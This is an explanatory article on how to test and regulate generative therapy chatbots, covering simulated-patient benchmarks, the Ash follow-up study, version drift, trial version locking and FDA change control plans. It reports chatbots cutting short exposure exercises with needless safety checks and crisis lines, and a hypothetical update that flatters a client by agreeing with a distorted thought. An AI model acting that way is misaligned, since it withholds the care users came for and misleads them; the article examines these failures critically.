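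In the study, four models responded to 250 moments from invented therapy sessions. In one, a client is reliving a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating, which keeps her in the memory. Qwen 3.5 122B told the client that she was safe in the room and asked her to breathe in slowly through her nose. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and mentioned a crisis line. In another case, Gemini treated a client's memory of being held hostage as an ongoing emergency and told her to follow instructions from the authorities on the scene.

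Three other language models graded the replies. In the 175 moments of high but not immediate risk, all four models acknowledged the client's distress at least 90% of the time, but their scores for therapeutic appropriateness ranged from 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 0.6 for Qwen and Gemini and 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B. Suhas and colleagues also report that scores collapsed at the highest level of risk, but they had only six such moments, and the paper gives two different scores for them. Sonnet gets 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

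In a second test, the models helped clients challenge unhelpful thoughts, as in CBT. When the researchers added a sentence about self-harm to 29 of the exercises, Sonnet completed nearly all of them but often added a safety check, GPT-OSS left more exercises unfinished, and Qwen and Gemini carried on as before. These results only partly match those of the exposure test, although Suhas and colleagues say the pattern repeats. Sonnet had done best in that test, and Qwen and Gemini had done badly. The grading is also open to question, because when a client mentions self-harm, many therapists would want to ask about it before returning to the exercise.

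The title claims more than the experiment can support. Showing that safety training caused the bad replies would require comparing the same model before and after that training, but the researchers compared four finished models that differ in size, developer and much else. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across the models and from 0.67 to 0.86 across the graders, so the choice of grader mattered about as much as the choice of model.

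The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose a company sells an exposure therapy chatbot, and the company that supplies the model releases a new one that offers crisis lines more readily and scores better on every general safety test. The seller would have good reason to install it, but the chatbot might then interrupt the exposure exercises meant to help patients.

### Simulated patients

The clients in these tests were simulated, so a researcher can send the same suicidal message to the old and new versions of a chatbot a hundred times each, before release and without endangering anyone. Because many trials exclude people at risk of suicide, a simulation may be the only controlled comparison of how two versions would answer them.

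A language model can also play the patient over a longer exchange. In a test called SIM-VAIL, a model plays a user with a vulnerability, such as mania, and an aim, such as getting permission for something risky, and talks to the chatbot for up to ten turns. Slingshot's chatbot Ash averaged 1.39 for concerning behavior, compared with a median of 4.48 for nine leading general models. When a different model did the grading, the scores rose to 2.47 and 5.47, but Ash still scored lower. Simulations may therefore be more reliable for ranking two versions than for giving either an absolute score.

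Tests with simulated users cannot show whether anyone gets better. Suhas and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models played the users of popular character chatbots, and 34.4% of the conversations led to psychological deterioration, as measured partly by the PHQ-9. The result is therefore a prediction of how people might have answered the questionnaire. A real person might ignore a bad reply, or be upset by one that would not affect a simulated user's score.

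The simulated patient and the grader are models too, and their suppliers update and retire them. If a company tests its chatbot this spring and again next spring with a newer simulated patient, a change in the score could come from the chatbot or the simulated patient. Suhas and colleagues accept that such tests are "not a substitute for clinical trials" and recommend that a system pass them first.

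### A year with Ash

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the longest published follow-up of people using a generative mental health chatbot. The study followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months as they used Ash. Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, built it by further training a general-purpose language model on more than 900,000 hours of mental health transcripts. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, and a fourth holds shares in the company.

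Depression fell by an effect size of 0.93 in ten weeks and anxiety by 0.79, and both improvements lasted to 12 months, but the study had no control group. If the researchers divided the average change by the spread of starting scores, 0.93 is about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9. The waiting-list group in the Therabot trial, which started at nearly the same average score, improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without a chatbot, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A statistical analysis of how the uncontrolled study's participants changed over time also put 57% of them in a group the researchers call non-responders.

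"Up to 12 months" is how long the researchers followed participants, most of whom used Ash for much less time. Participants averaged 82 messages a week in the first six weeks, but only 35% used it at all between months six and twelve. If Ash did help, most of the benefit at 12 months must have come from the early weeks and lasted, as the benefit of the app in Mexico seems to have done.

The safety results are encouraging but limited. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as a possible crisis, and clinicians judged that it had directed the user to suitable help each time. They found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 missed crisis in 400 sessions, or about 19 across the whole study. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts.

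Hull and colleagues collected their data between May 15, 2025 and September 15, 2026. In the main text, they give no version number and do not say whether Slingshot kept the system fixed during those 16 months. Slingshot probably changed it, because the data came from the company's routine quality monitoring of a product on general sale, and the paper's count of 18 active safety guardrails "as of September 2026" suggests that the number changes. The researchers also ran their safety benchmarks on Ash without its guardrails, but do not say whether participants had used the same model.

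Participants who had reached month 12 by September 15, 2026 must have joined by September 15, 2025. Their first six weeks, when they used Ash most, therefore all fell between mid-May and late October 2025. If Slingshot published just the changes it made in those five and a half months, readers would know which versions most of these participants' conversations were with.

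## When a trial result carries over to a changed model

Even if readers had a complete list of the changes Slingshot made to Ash, they would have to work out which ones mattered. Correcting a spelling mistake doesn't change the treatment, but switching to a new base model may leave it much the same or turn it into a different treatment with the same name. Researchers who study cause and effect were working on this problem before generative chatbots existed.

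### What "the effect of the chatbot" means

Suppose a depressed woman would score 12 on the PHQ-9 after eight weeks without a chatbot, 8 after using version A and 11 after using version B. A treatment's effect on her is the difference between her scores with and without it, which is 4 points for version A and 1 point for version B. Any statement of the chatbot's effect on her therefore has to specify the version.

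The standard theory of causal inference avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a treatment has only one version, or that a given person's outcome would be the same under every version. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) shows what researchers can still learn when that assumption is false. In the paper's main example, each surgeon's way of performing an operation counts as a separate version of the treatment.

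Even if nobody recorded who got which version of a chatbot, a randomized trial still gives a valid estimate of the average effect of the versions in use during the study. Suppose version A lowers symptom scores by an average of 4 points, version B lowers them by 1, and half the chatbot group used each. The estimated benefit will be about 2.5 points, which is correct for the trial, but a customer who can get only version B should expect a benefit of 1 point.

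In surgery, the average result across surgeons is often what a patient needs, because she usually can't choose her surgeon and next year's surgeons will be mostly the same people as this year's. Chatbot users can't choose their version either, but the seller may have withdrawn every version in the trial by the time they sign up. The average result across those versions would then describe a mix that no future user will get.

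To estimate the effect of each version, researchers need to know who used which one, and the groups they compare have to be similar. In a chatbot trial, the version usually depends on the date. Researchers can compare people who joined in the spring and used version A with spring controls, and people who joined in the fall and used version B with fall controls. Both comparisons are fair, but if the fall participants were more severely depressed, a difference between the two results could come from the participants rather than the update.

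A model update can affect some of a trial's outcomes without affecting others. When researchers made an open model warmer or colder, users' depression and anxiety did not differ between versions, but users of the warmer versions became more interested in having an AI companion. A trial's result for PHQ-9 scores might therefore still hold after an update that makes its findings about dependence or crisis replies obsolete.

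Control conditions also have different versions, since distressed people who once looked for videos may now turn to ChatGPT. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a statement such as "treatment is better than control" always refers to the versions of each that people were getting at the time. A chatbot that never changes could therefore still lose its advantage as the alternatives improve.

Many familiar treatments are as loosely defined as "CBT from a chatbot." *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which can mean a few days or many months, with or without bottles. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses preventing obesity, which could involve diet, exercise or surgery.

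### Why reweighting participants cannot fix it

Statisticians already have methods for applying a trial's result to a different group of people. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them in a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, whose members study how medicines work in large populations.

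Suppose a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 4 points in graduates and 2 points in other people. A trial in which 60% of participants are graduates would find an average benefit of 3.2 points. If only 30% of a town's residents are graduates, researchers can give graduates less weight and forecast a benefit of 2.6 points for the town. This works if they have measured every characteristic that alters the effect and the trial included enough people of each kind.

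Researchers can give non-graduates more weight because the trial included some, but reweighting cannot forecast the effect of a new base model that no participant used. To forecast that effect, they need either new data or a reason to believe that the new model works in the same way as the tested one.

### Testing a principle instead of a product

App developers had a similar problem before language models. Murray (2016) imagined an iPhone app to promote exercise whose development began in 2008. If its trial took five or six years to reach publication, the phone's software would have changed so much that the app might feel out of date or not work at all.

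*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr et al., 2015) proposed that researchers test an intervention principle, meaning the strategy an app is supposed to deliver, rather than one frozen version of the app. They could then repair and improve the software during the trial, as long as it kept delivering the same strategy.

The proposal divides an app into five parts. The aims are what the app is for, such as reducing depression, and the behavioral strategies are how it is meant to achieve them, such as setting goals. The elements are the things users interact with, such as a mood diary. The characteristics are the form those elements take, and the workflow determines when users get them. The aims, the strategies and the trial's main outcome measures normally stay fixed throughout. The elements, characteristics and workflow may change, except for any that the researchers are testing.

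Before the trial, the researchers write a principle statement that names the strategies, any important elements and the aim. For the diet app MyFitnessPal, Mohr suggests a statement that the app uses goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, delivered through logs and charts, to promote weight loss and exercise. Adding a barcode scanner would be acceptable because it only makes food easier to log. Adding a social network probably would not be acceptable, because users might then lose weight to avoid embarrassment in front of friends, which is a different strategy.

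A statement that specified every detail would be too narrow because it would amount to freezing the app, while one that mentioned no technology would be too broad because it could equally describe a human therapist. Several small changes can add up to a large one, so the researchers should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. They should publish every change and their reasons for it.

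Finally, they would treat the app's version as a possible moderator, meaning something that makes an effect stronger or weaker. They would estimate whether the app's advantage over the control group differed between versions.

### A principle statement for a CBT chatbot

The statement for an invented trial might read: "This trial tests a chatbot that uses daily text conversations to help adults with depression plan rewarding activities and question unhelpful thoughts, with the aim of reducing their PHQ-9 scores at eight weeks." The table shows how the statement applies to some changes the seller might want to make halfway through the trial.

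| Proposed change | Part affected | Decision under the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type and a voice option for replies | Characteristics | The larger type is fine; the voice option is not, because the statement specifies text |
| Moving the daily check-in from morning to evening | Workflow | Allowed |
| Sending the check-in when the phone detects that the user has barely moved all day | Workflow, and perhaps strategy | Needs review, because the message now also gives feedback on behavior |
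| Adding a forum where users report their activities to each other | Strategy | Not allowed, because it adds social pressure |
| Measuring success by well-being instead of PHQ-9 scores | Aim and outcome | Requires a new trial |
| Replacing the base model | None of the parts named in the statement | Allowed on paper |

The first five decisions are reasonable, and a committee could make them quickly. The last decision matters most for a generative chatbot, but the statement contains almost no guidance on it.

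### Where the principle breaks down

Suppose a user writes, "Everyone at work despises me." With the old model, the chatbot asks what her colleagues have done to make her think so, and whether any of them have been friendly. With the new model, it says that her workplace sounds toxic and that she deserves better, which agrees with the thought instead of questioning it. The seller can still truthfully say that the strategy has not changed, because the chatbot has the same instructions to question unhelpful thoughts.

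A conventional app has the strategy built into its software, so if it includes a mood diary, every user gets the same one. A generative chatbot is only instructed to follow the strategy, and the base model determines how well its replies do so. An update can also alter tone, flattery and replies to users in crisis at the same time, as OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT have done, without changing the principle statement.

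Tone would normally count as a characteristic, so researchers could change it freely. But in the pilot with Afghan women, instructions that mainly affected how GPT-4 responded to distress may have changed scores on a symptom scale by several points. If that result holds up, the way a chatbot responds can matter as much as any named CBT technique. The researchers could add "in a warm tone" to the statement, but they would then have to specify how warm the tone should be and at what point it becomes flattery.

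Mohr and his co-authors also assumed that changes would usually be "relatively minor and infrequent", because they took time and money to make. That assumption was sensible in 2015 but does not hold for generative chatbots.

The researchers who made this proposal have not always needed to change their apps during a trial. *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2019) tested IntelliCare, a set of 12 small apps, each built around one strategy. The team recruited 301 people with depression or anxiety over ten months and made no substantive changes to the apps during the trial.

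But that trial did test principles in another way, by randomly assigning participants to have a human coach or not, and to get weekly suggestions of new apps or not. Anxiety fell more among people with a coach (*p* = 0.03), while the difference in depression narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). A finding that coaching helps people benefit from self-help apps could remain useful after those 12 apps have disappeared, though it too would need checking with very different software.

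The 2015 proposal separates a treatment's effect into two steps, which may be its most useful idea for generative chatbots. First the chatbot gets people to do something, such as plan more rewarding activities, and then doing it improves their mood. A new base model could easily break the first step, but it is not obvious how it could change the second. After an update, a seller could check within a week or two whether users were still planning activities and carrying them out. This should take far fewer people than detecting a difference in PHQ-9 scores.

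This check would miss any benefit or harm that bypasses the planned activities, such as the feeling that someone is listening.

### Human therapists vary too

A defender of chatbots could reply that therapists also differ from one another and from day to day. Psychotherapy researchers still run trials, and health services use the results to decide which therapies to offer. The researchers make treatment more consistent by giving therapists a manual, training and supervising them, and checking recordings of their sessions to see how closely they follow the manual (fidelity). The IntelliCare coaches also had a manual, and one of its authors trained and monitored them.

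Mohr and his co-authors doubt that these methods ever make a therapy as uniform as a drug, and note that clinics rarely deliver a therapy the way the trial did. It would be inconsistent to accept evidence from therapy trials but reject all evidence about a chatbot because its replies vary. Variation between replies from the same version is not a serious problem, because a trial with thousands of conversations averages over it.

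The comparison is much weaker for updates, because differences between therapists partly cancel out across a clinic. Suppose therapists' effects on their patients vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average across a clinic's 25 therapists will typically be within about 0.04 of the average for all therapists, and it will hardly change when one leaves. A company that replaces its chatbot's base model has in effect replaced all 25 therapists with copies of one new therapist. If models vary as much as therapists do, the chatbot's average effect could easily change by 0.2. Any new fault would also affect every user at once, whereas a bad therapist harms only her own patients.

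A fidelity check also depends on the therapist staying the same. A supervisor who has listened to ten of a therapist's sessions has some reason to expect the eleventh to be similar. Ten good transcripts from the old base model are much weaker evidence about the new one. The supplier may have trained the new model to please general users who want quick reassurance, which a CBT manual might advise against.

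In other respects, fidelity is easier to check in chatbots. The seller may already have every conversation in writing, and can send identical messages to the old and new versions before any patient uses the new one. For the invented CBT chatbot, the seller could measure how often replies prompt the patient for evidence against an unhelpful thought, and how often they simply affirm it. The researchers could include a minimum standard for both in the principle statement and test every new version against it. The statement would then restrict what the chatbot does as well as what its developers intend.

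Fidelity checks can rule out some bad updates, but they can't replace measuring symptoms, because a high score would not establish that patients get better. A therapist can follow a manual perfectly and be cold, and a model can ask for evidence so mechanically that users stop replying.

### Knowledge that outlasts a product

The 2026 editorial in *JMIR Mental Health* makes a broader version of the same argument. Torous and his co-authors, who include Stephen Schueller from the 2015 proposal, want studies designed around a phenomenon and not just a particular tool. They prefer studies that cover more than one model, version or population and identify the ingredients responsible for a benefit. They regard most research on retired models as historical for the same reason.

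That judgment is reasonable for a study that sends a few invented messages to an old version of ChatGPT. It is too harsh for a long randomized trial, which will often finish after its model has been retired. If journals rejected such trials, researchers would have a reason to run shorter ones, and nobody would find out whether benefits last. The editorial allows some exceptions with a strong justification. Its benchmark for new results is the average effect in earlier trials, many of which tested old programs, so the editors do use evidence from old products when it is pooled.

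Pooling trials has not yet reliably identified the active ingredients. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) looked for 34 ingredients, such as relaxation and problem-solving, in 169 app trials with 41,807 participants. They coded both the apps and the comparison groups by individual ingredient because two products labeled "CBT" might differ considerably in content. Most ingredients were associated with improvement in depression, and apps with more of them tended to do better.

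These are correlations between trials, since nobody randomly assigned the ingredients to the apps. The average app contained nearly seven ingredients, and many of them had associations about as large as the average effect of a whole app. Kraiss and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ingredients often occur together. If so, each ingredient's association may reflect the effect of the whole combination.

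The results for rarer ingredients are even less dependable. The paper's summary lists desensitization, which gradually accustoms people to what they fear, among the ingredients most strongly linked with improvement in depression. But only two of the groups with depression scores received it, and the association became significant only after the researchers removed outliers. So a developer could not safely conclude that a new chatbot will work because it contains the right ingredients.

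### How much an old trial should count

A seller that has just changed its base model usually has a large trial of the old version and very little data on the new one. It could use a statistical method called borrowing, which means counting the old result as evidence about the new version but giving it less weight. This is a compromise between ignoring the old trial and treating the two versions as identical.

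Suppose the old version had an effect size of 0.4 in the chatbot's favor, with a standard error of 0.1, about what a trial of 400 people would give. A small trial of the new version finds only 0.1, with a standard error of 0.3, as might be expected from 44 people. If the versions are identical, the seller can pool the two results as in a meta-analysis, with weights of 100 (1 ÷ 0.1²) for the old trial and 11.1 (1 ÷ 0.3²) for the new one:

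(100 × 0.4 + 11.1 × 0.1) ÷ 111.1 = 0.37

Now suppose that updates can change the true effect. The change is zero on average, because some updates help and others hurt, but it has a standard deviation of 0.2. About one update in forty would then wipe out the old benefit completely. The old trial is now less informative about the new version, so its variance rises from 0.1² to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and its weight falls to 20:

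(20 × 0.4 + 11.1 × 0.1) ÷ 31.1 = 0.29

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of drift, meaning the standard deviation of the change in the true effect.

| Assumed drift | Share of the weight given to the old trial | Estimated effect of the new version (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 90% | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.56) |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.35 (0.09 to 0.60) |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.29 (−0.06 to 0.64) |
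| 0.5 | 26% | 0.18 (−0.33 to 0.68) |
| Unlimited (old trial ignored) | 0% | 0.10 (−0.49 to 0.69) |

The seller could report a clear benefit or no clear benefit from the same data, depending on how much drift it assumes, which neither trial measured. The two results differ by 0.3, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large between trials of these sizes. A standard estimate of drift from these results would therefore be zero, which would support using the row of the table most favorable to the seller. But the estimate would be zero only because 44 people are too few to reveal any drift.

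Mohr and his co-authors sketch a related model for combining a series of trials in which the app changes each time. It multiplies the best effect the app could have by a fraction that depends on the version and another that depends on how much people use it. Because the version fraction lies between 0 and 1, an update can weaken a helpful app in this model but can never make it harmful. The authors present the formula as an illustration that needs refining, and suggest adding random variation between trials. For a generative chatbot, that variation would have to allow for a benefit turning into a harm.

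### Where a figure for drift could come from

No formula gives the drift figure. The most direct evidence would come from trials that randomly assign people to the old or new version of the same chatbot, but a precise estimate would take many of them. If the true drift were 0.2, ten such trials with 200 people each would typically narrow it only to between 0.1 and 0.4. In the example, the estimated effect of the new version would be 0.35 if the drift were 0.1 and 0.20 if it were 0.4.

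If researchers in existing trials recorded the date of every update, they could compare the chatbot's advantage over the control group before and after each one, though the participants might also have changed.

Differences between published trials probably overstate how much a chatbot's effect changes from one version to the next. The true effects in the pool of 14 generative chatbot trials had an estimated standard deviation of 0.58, but those trials covered unrelated products and very different patients. Two versions of one chatbot share their exercises, interface and customers, so their effects should usually be more alike. Kraiss and colleagues also found that most of the variation in effects on depression, beyond what chance would produce, was between studies. They report this variation as a percentage, which doesn't show the absolute size of drift, and their analysis can't separate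 differences in software from differences in participants or comparators.

Comparing two model versions' replies costs much less than comparing their users' symptoms. If several trials showed that updates with little effect on fidelity scores also had little effect on PHQ-9 scores, a seller could justify a small drift figure for the next update that passed the same checks. The seller would need a separate figure for each outcome, including crisis replies.

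Until such evidence exists, the seller can at least publish the result for several values of drift and state the value at which the conclusion changes. In this example, the 95% range starts to include zero when drift exceeds about 0.16. Anyone who thinks a new base model could plausibly change the effect by more than that should regard the new version's benefit as unproven, however good the old trial was.

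## Trials that lock the version, and regulators' rules for later changes

In a version-locked trial, researchers keep the system version fixed from the first participant to the last, so the result applies to one treatment and they do not need to estimate drift within the trial. The lock ends with the trial, and the seller then needs a way to change the product without retesting it from the beginning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes in advance, but has not yet done so for a generative therapy chatbot.

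### How to lock a generative chatbot

The first layer to lock is the base model, because another company is most likely to change it. The safest choice is a model with published weights, which the researchers download and run on their own server. They record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if any of the model's billions of numbers changes. They also have to keep the same numerical precision and the same software for running the model, since rounding the numbers to save memory can alter replies.

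If the researchers need a commercial model, they should request a dated snapshot instead of an alias and get the supplier's written commitment to keep it running. In the hypothetical three-year trial, participants used the chatbot from month 9 to month 27, so the snapshot would have to stay available for at least 18 months. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software past the FDA, similarly advises sellers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes with the supplier now.

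The other layers are easier to freeze because the researchers or the seller control most of them. They save the system prompt, reference material, safety filters and interface under a single version number, copy any live web pages the chatbot relies on, and block app updates for participants. For every reply, the software logs that version number, the model name the supplier returned, the time, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely word fragment.

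Finally, the researchers need a fixed set of test messages to check whether the locked chatbot has changed. Before the first participant joins, they might send 50 messages 20 times each and count how many of the 1,000 replies suggest seeing a professional. Suppose 30% do. If they repeat the test every week, chance alone will usually move the figure by no more than 4 percentage points, so a jump to 40% would mean that something had changed. Over six months of weekly tests, a 4-point threshold would produce about one false alarm, while a 7-point threshold would avoid nearly all false alarms.

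In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning such a test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. A rerun can detect only changes that affect replies to the test messages, so the set of messages should include crises, ordinary complaints and long conversations.

### What still varies under a lock

Locking the version fixes the probability of each possible reply, but the software still picks replies at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely next word or word fragment every time, but replies may still vary because of tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many requests the server is handling. A temperature of zero may also make the chatbot repetitive, so researchers would be testing a worse product to get more consistent replies.

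Each participant's history also becomes part of the model's input, so by week six the chatbot is responding to very different text for each person. This variation is part of the treatment, provided the rules for what the chatbot remembers stay the same. A supplier's own filters are a bigger problem, because the supplier may change them without renaming the model snapshot.

Researchers can lock the version of a commercial model only for as long as the supplier keeps running it. Their protocol should therefore state in advance whether, if the supplier announces a retirement date for the model, they would stop recruiting or continue with a new model and analyze the later participants separately.

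### What CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI require

CONSORT-AI is a 2020 checklist for reporting randomized trials of AI systems, and SPIRIT-AI is its companion for trial protocols. Under CONSORT-AI, authors must state which version of the algorithm they used. According to its explanatory notes, they should also report whether earlier studies used the same version and whether it changed during the trial, including what changed and why. Under SPIRIT-AI, the protocol should state the version and any changes the researchers expect. Authors must also describe how they looked for the system's errors and say whether other people can access it.

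Neither checklist requires trials to lock the version. Both were written before generative chatbots became common, and the experts who wrote them left continuously learning systems for a later edition. "Algorithm version" was a reasonable term for software that reads X-rays, which may come as one numbered product. For a chatbot, an author can name only the base model and appear to comply without describing any of the other five layers.

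Many authors do not report even that much. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials of all kinds of medical AI. The median trial met 90% of the checklist's requirements, but the algorithm version was among the items most often left out. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required the checklist.

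Chatbot trials also vary in how fully they describe the product. Campellone and colleagues described Woebot's generative version almost fully, whereas Kuta and colleagues did not name the base model of ChatMind, the product they set out to evaluate. Journals could fix much of this by requiring a one-page table that lists each layer's version and the dates of any changes.

### The case against locking, and the reply

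Locking a chatbot's version for a trial also keeps its faults in place. Tess's developers could not fix its language errors during the trial, even though participants complained about them. Mohr and his colleagues objected that freezing an app means researchers evaluate outdated software. The problem is more serious when the fault is dangerous. Researchers who had locked a trial to the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have had to explain to an ethics committee why participants could not have the October version, which handled conversations about psychosis far better.

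Locking the version also makes the tested version more likely to be obsolete by the time the result appears. The seller has to run two systems if it updates the product for its customers in the meantime, and its best engineers will probably work on the newer one.

Defenders of locking can reply that an unlocked trial also becomes outdated, and its result is harder to interpret. If a locked chatbot fails to reduce depression, readers know which system failed, but if the chatbot changed several times, the trial will rarely be large enough to show whether one of the versions worked. Locking also lets investigators trace a harmful reply to a known system and reproduce the conditions that led to it.

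The strongest reason to lock the version may be that it allows later versions to be compared with it. To show that its next version is no worse, a seller needs an old version that still runs and has a known effect. A locked trial on published weights provides both, for as long as someone keeps the files. For a first trial of a new kind of chatbot, that seems worth delaying improvements, if the researchers have a way to deal with emergencies.

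### Emergency safety fixes

Suppose that four months into a trial, a participant writes, "I've got the pills lined up," and the chatbot's crisis filter misses it. Researchers should fix the filter without waiting for the trial to end. US rules for medical device trials let them depart from their plan in an emergency to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, provided the sponsor reports the change to the FDA within five working days.

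A good protocol defines beforehand which events count as emergencies, such as the chatbot missing a statement of suicidal intent or giving advice on how to self-harm. It also names someone independent of the seller who can pause the chatbot. Staff contact the affected participant at once and read all new messages until the fix is ready. The developers change the smallest layer that solves the problem, such as the filter. They then rerun the test set, give every participant the new version at the same time, and record the date and reason for the change.

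The main analysis still compares everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the comparator. A second analysis, also planned beforehand, leaves out people who used the chatbot after the fix and controls who were in the trial over the same period. Because few participants set off a crisis filter, the two analyses should give nearly the same symptom result, so the emergency has done little harm to the trial.

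Replacing the base model to fix a missed crisis would be different, because it would change every reply to every participant. If the model itself is too dangerous to keep using, the researchers should end the trial and start another. The decision is harder when a newer model is clearly safer but the old one has not harmed anyone. An independent safety committee has to make that decision, and it should first see the results of safety tests on both models.

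### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Once the FDA has authorized a medical device, the manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes as part of its original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps the same intended use. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorized them.

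FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers devices that use AI. A plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their likely benefits and risks. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the protocol should cover how the manufacturer will tell users about changes, what will trigger closer review after release, and how it would restore the earlier version.

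The table shows what an invented company might write. Its prescription chatbot for adults with depression beat an active control by 2 points on the PHQ-9 in a locked trial. The company expects that it will have to replace the base model within two years.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Replace the base model with a later dated snapshot from the same supplier, and adapt the system prompt if necessary. The exercises, intended patients and crisis procedure stay the same. |
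| Validation before patients use it | Run 1,000 different simulated crisis conversations, with no crisis missed. Check that replies question unhelpful thoughts at least as often as before, within 5 percentage points. |
| Validation with patients | Randomly assign consenting patients to the old or new version for eight weeks. The new version passes if the 95% range rules out a loss of more than 1 point on the PHQ-9. |
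| Release | Tell patients and prescribers, start with 5% of patients, keep the old version ready, and return to it if missed crises or complaints exceed a set rate. |
| Impact assessment | The new model may follow instructions better, but it may also flatter patients, interrupt exercises or interact badly with the filters. For each risk, name the test that should detect it. |

If no crisis is missed in 1,000 simulated conversations, the true miss rate is below about 0.3% by the rule of three, but only for conversations like the simulated ones. For the comparison with patients, the company would need final scores from about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming the versions are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 5. Since patients need eight weeks on their assigned version, the company could not fit the whole comparison into 60 days' notice. It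 would have to start the comparison when a suitable new model came out, while the old one would still be available for many months.

A 1-point margin preserves at least half of a 2-point benefit when the model is replaced once. If the company keeps replacing the model and compares each new version only with the one before it, each replacement could lose almost a point, and after two replacements there might be no benefit left. A version that is truly half a point worse than its predecessor would still pass about 29% of the time. The plan should therefore limit the total loss since the original trial, which is much easier to check if the original model can still be run.

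It is unclear whether the FDA would approve this plan, because the company is asking for permission to install a model that does not exist yet and that its supplier will train for other purposes. It cannot describe the change as precisely as a company that intends to retrain a model on more data from the same hospitals. Its tests could also miss a fault nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. Limiting the plan to small changes within one model family would make approval more likely, but suppliers do not always offer small changes.

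### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot never received FDA authorization, and the company shut down the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Another reason she gave was that large language models had arrived faster than the agency could work out how to regulate them.

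That is the founder's account, and a company can have other commercial reasons for closing a product. Still, it shows the difficulty for a seller that wanted authorization. Woebot's scripted program was about as easy to lock and inspect as a chatbot can be, but its users could now talk to ChatGPT. A generative successor might have kept those users, but the company would have had to take it through a review whose rules nobody yet knew.

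### The advisory committee's meeting in November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, how to evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the committee discussed, a prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The patient in the example has repeatedly refused to see a therapist but is willing to try software.

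FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" for such a product, according to its approved minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Members wanted stronger comparators, as few exclusions as possible, and endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function and how often the device misses a safety event. They wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps. Almost none of the published trials would meet all of these criteria. Heinz and colleagues used a waiting list, for example, while the trials of Kai and Limbic Care had active controls but excluded many of the people at greatest risk.

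The committee wanted manufacturers to monitor their products after authorization for changes in performance, excessive use, adverse events and a gradual spread into uses the FDA had not approved. Several members thought the label should give information about the base model. If the label named the exact snapshot, a doctor could at least check whether the trial had tested that version.

Speakers disagreed about how to evaluate a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit, warned that evaluating one was nearly impossible, especially for an agency short of staff. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine drift before authorization instead of leaving it to later monitoring. Jacobson, Therabot's developer, thought companies should test their own systems continually while the FDA audited how they did it. Two speakers associated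 with MIT asked the FDA to require a technical interface that would let outside researchers test each product.

Jacobson's proposal is the most practical for an agency with limited staff, but it lets the seller evaluate its own updates. Combining it with the MIT proposal would reduce that problem, because outsiders could run tests the seller had not prepared for. A seller could also partly meet Abrams's demand. It can't test a future model, but it can run its chatbot on several existing ones before authorization and show how much the replies differ.

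The committee considered an over-the-counter version much riskier, especially one that would diagnose depression without a clinician. It was even more cautious about children and adolescents, for whom members wanted large trials run by specialists and strict limits on use.

### What has followed in 2026

The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition by late September 2026. At the November meeting, its device chief, Michelle Tarver, said the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none of this kind. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker, counts 1,614 on the FDA's list and also reports none. In July, the FDA cleared Motivista, an app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it doesn't use generative AI. Innolitics points to one cleared device that uses a large language model, UpDoc, but it isn't for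 mental health. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, used under a clinician's supervision.

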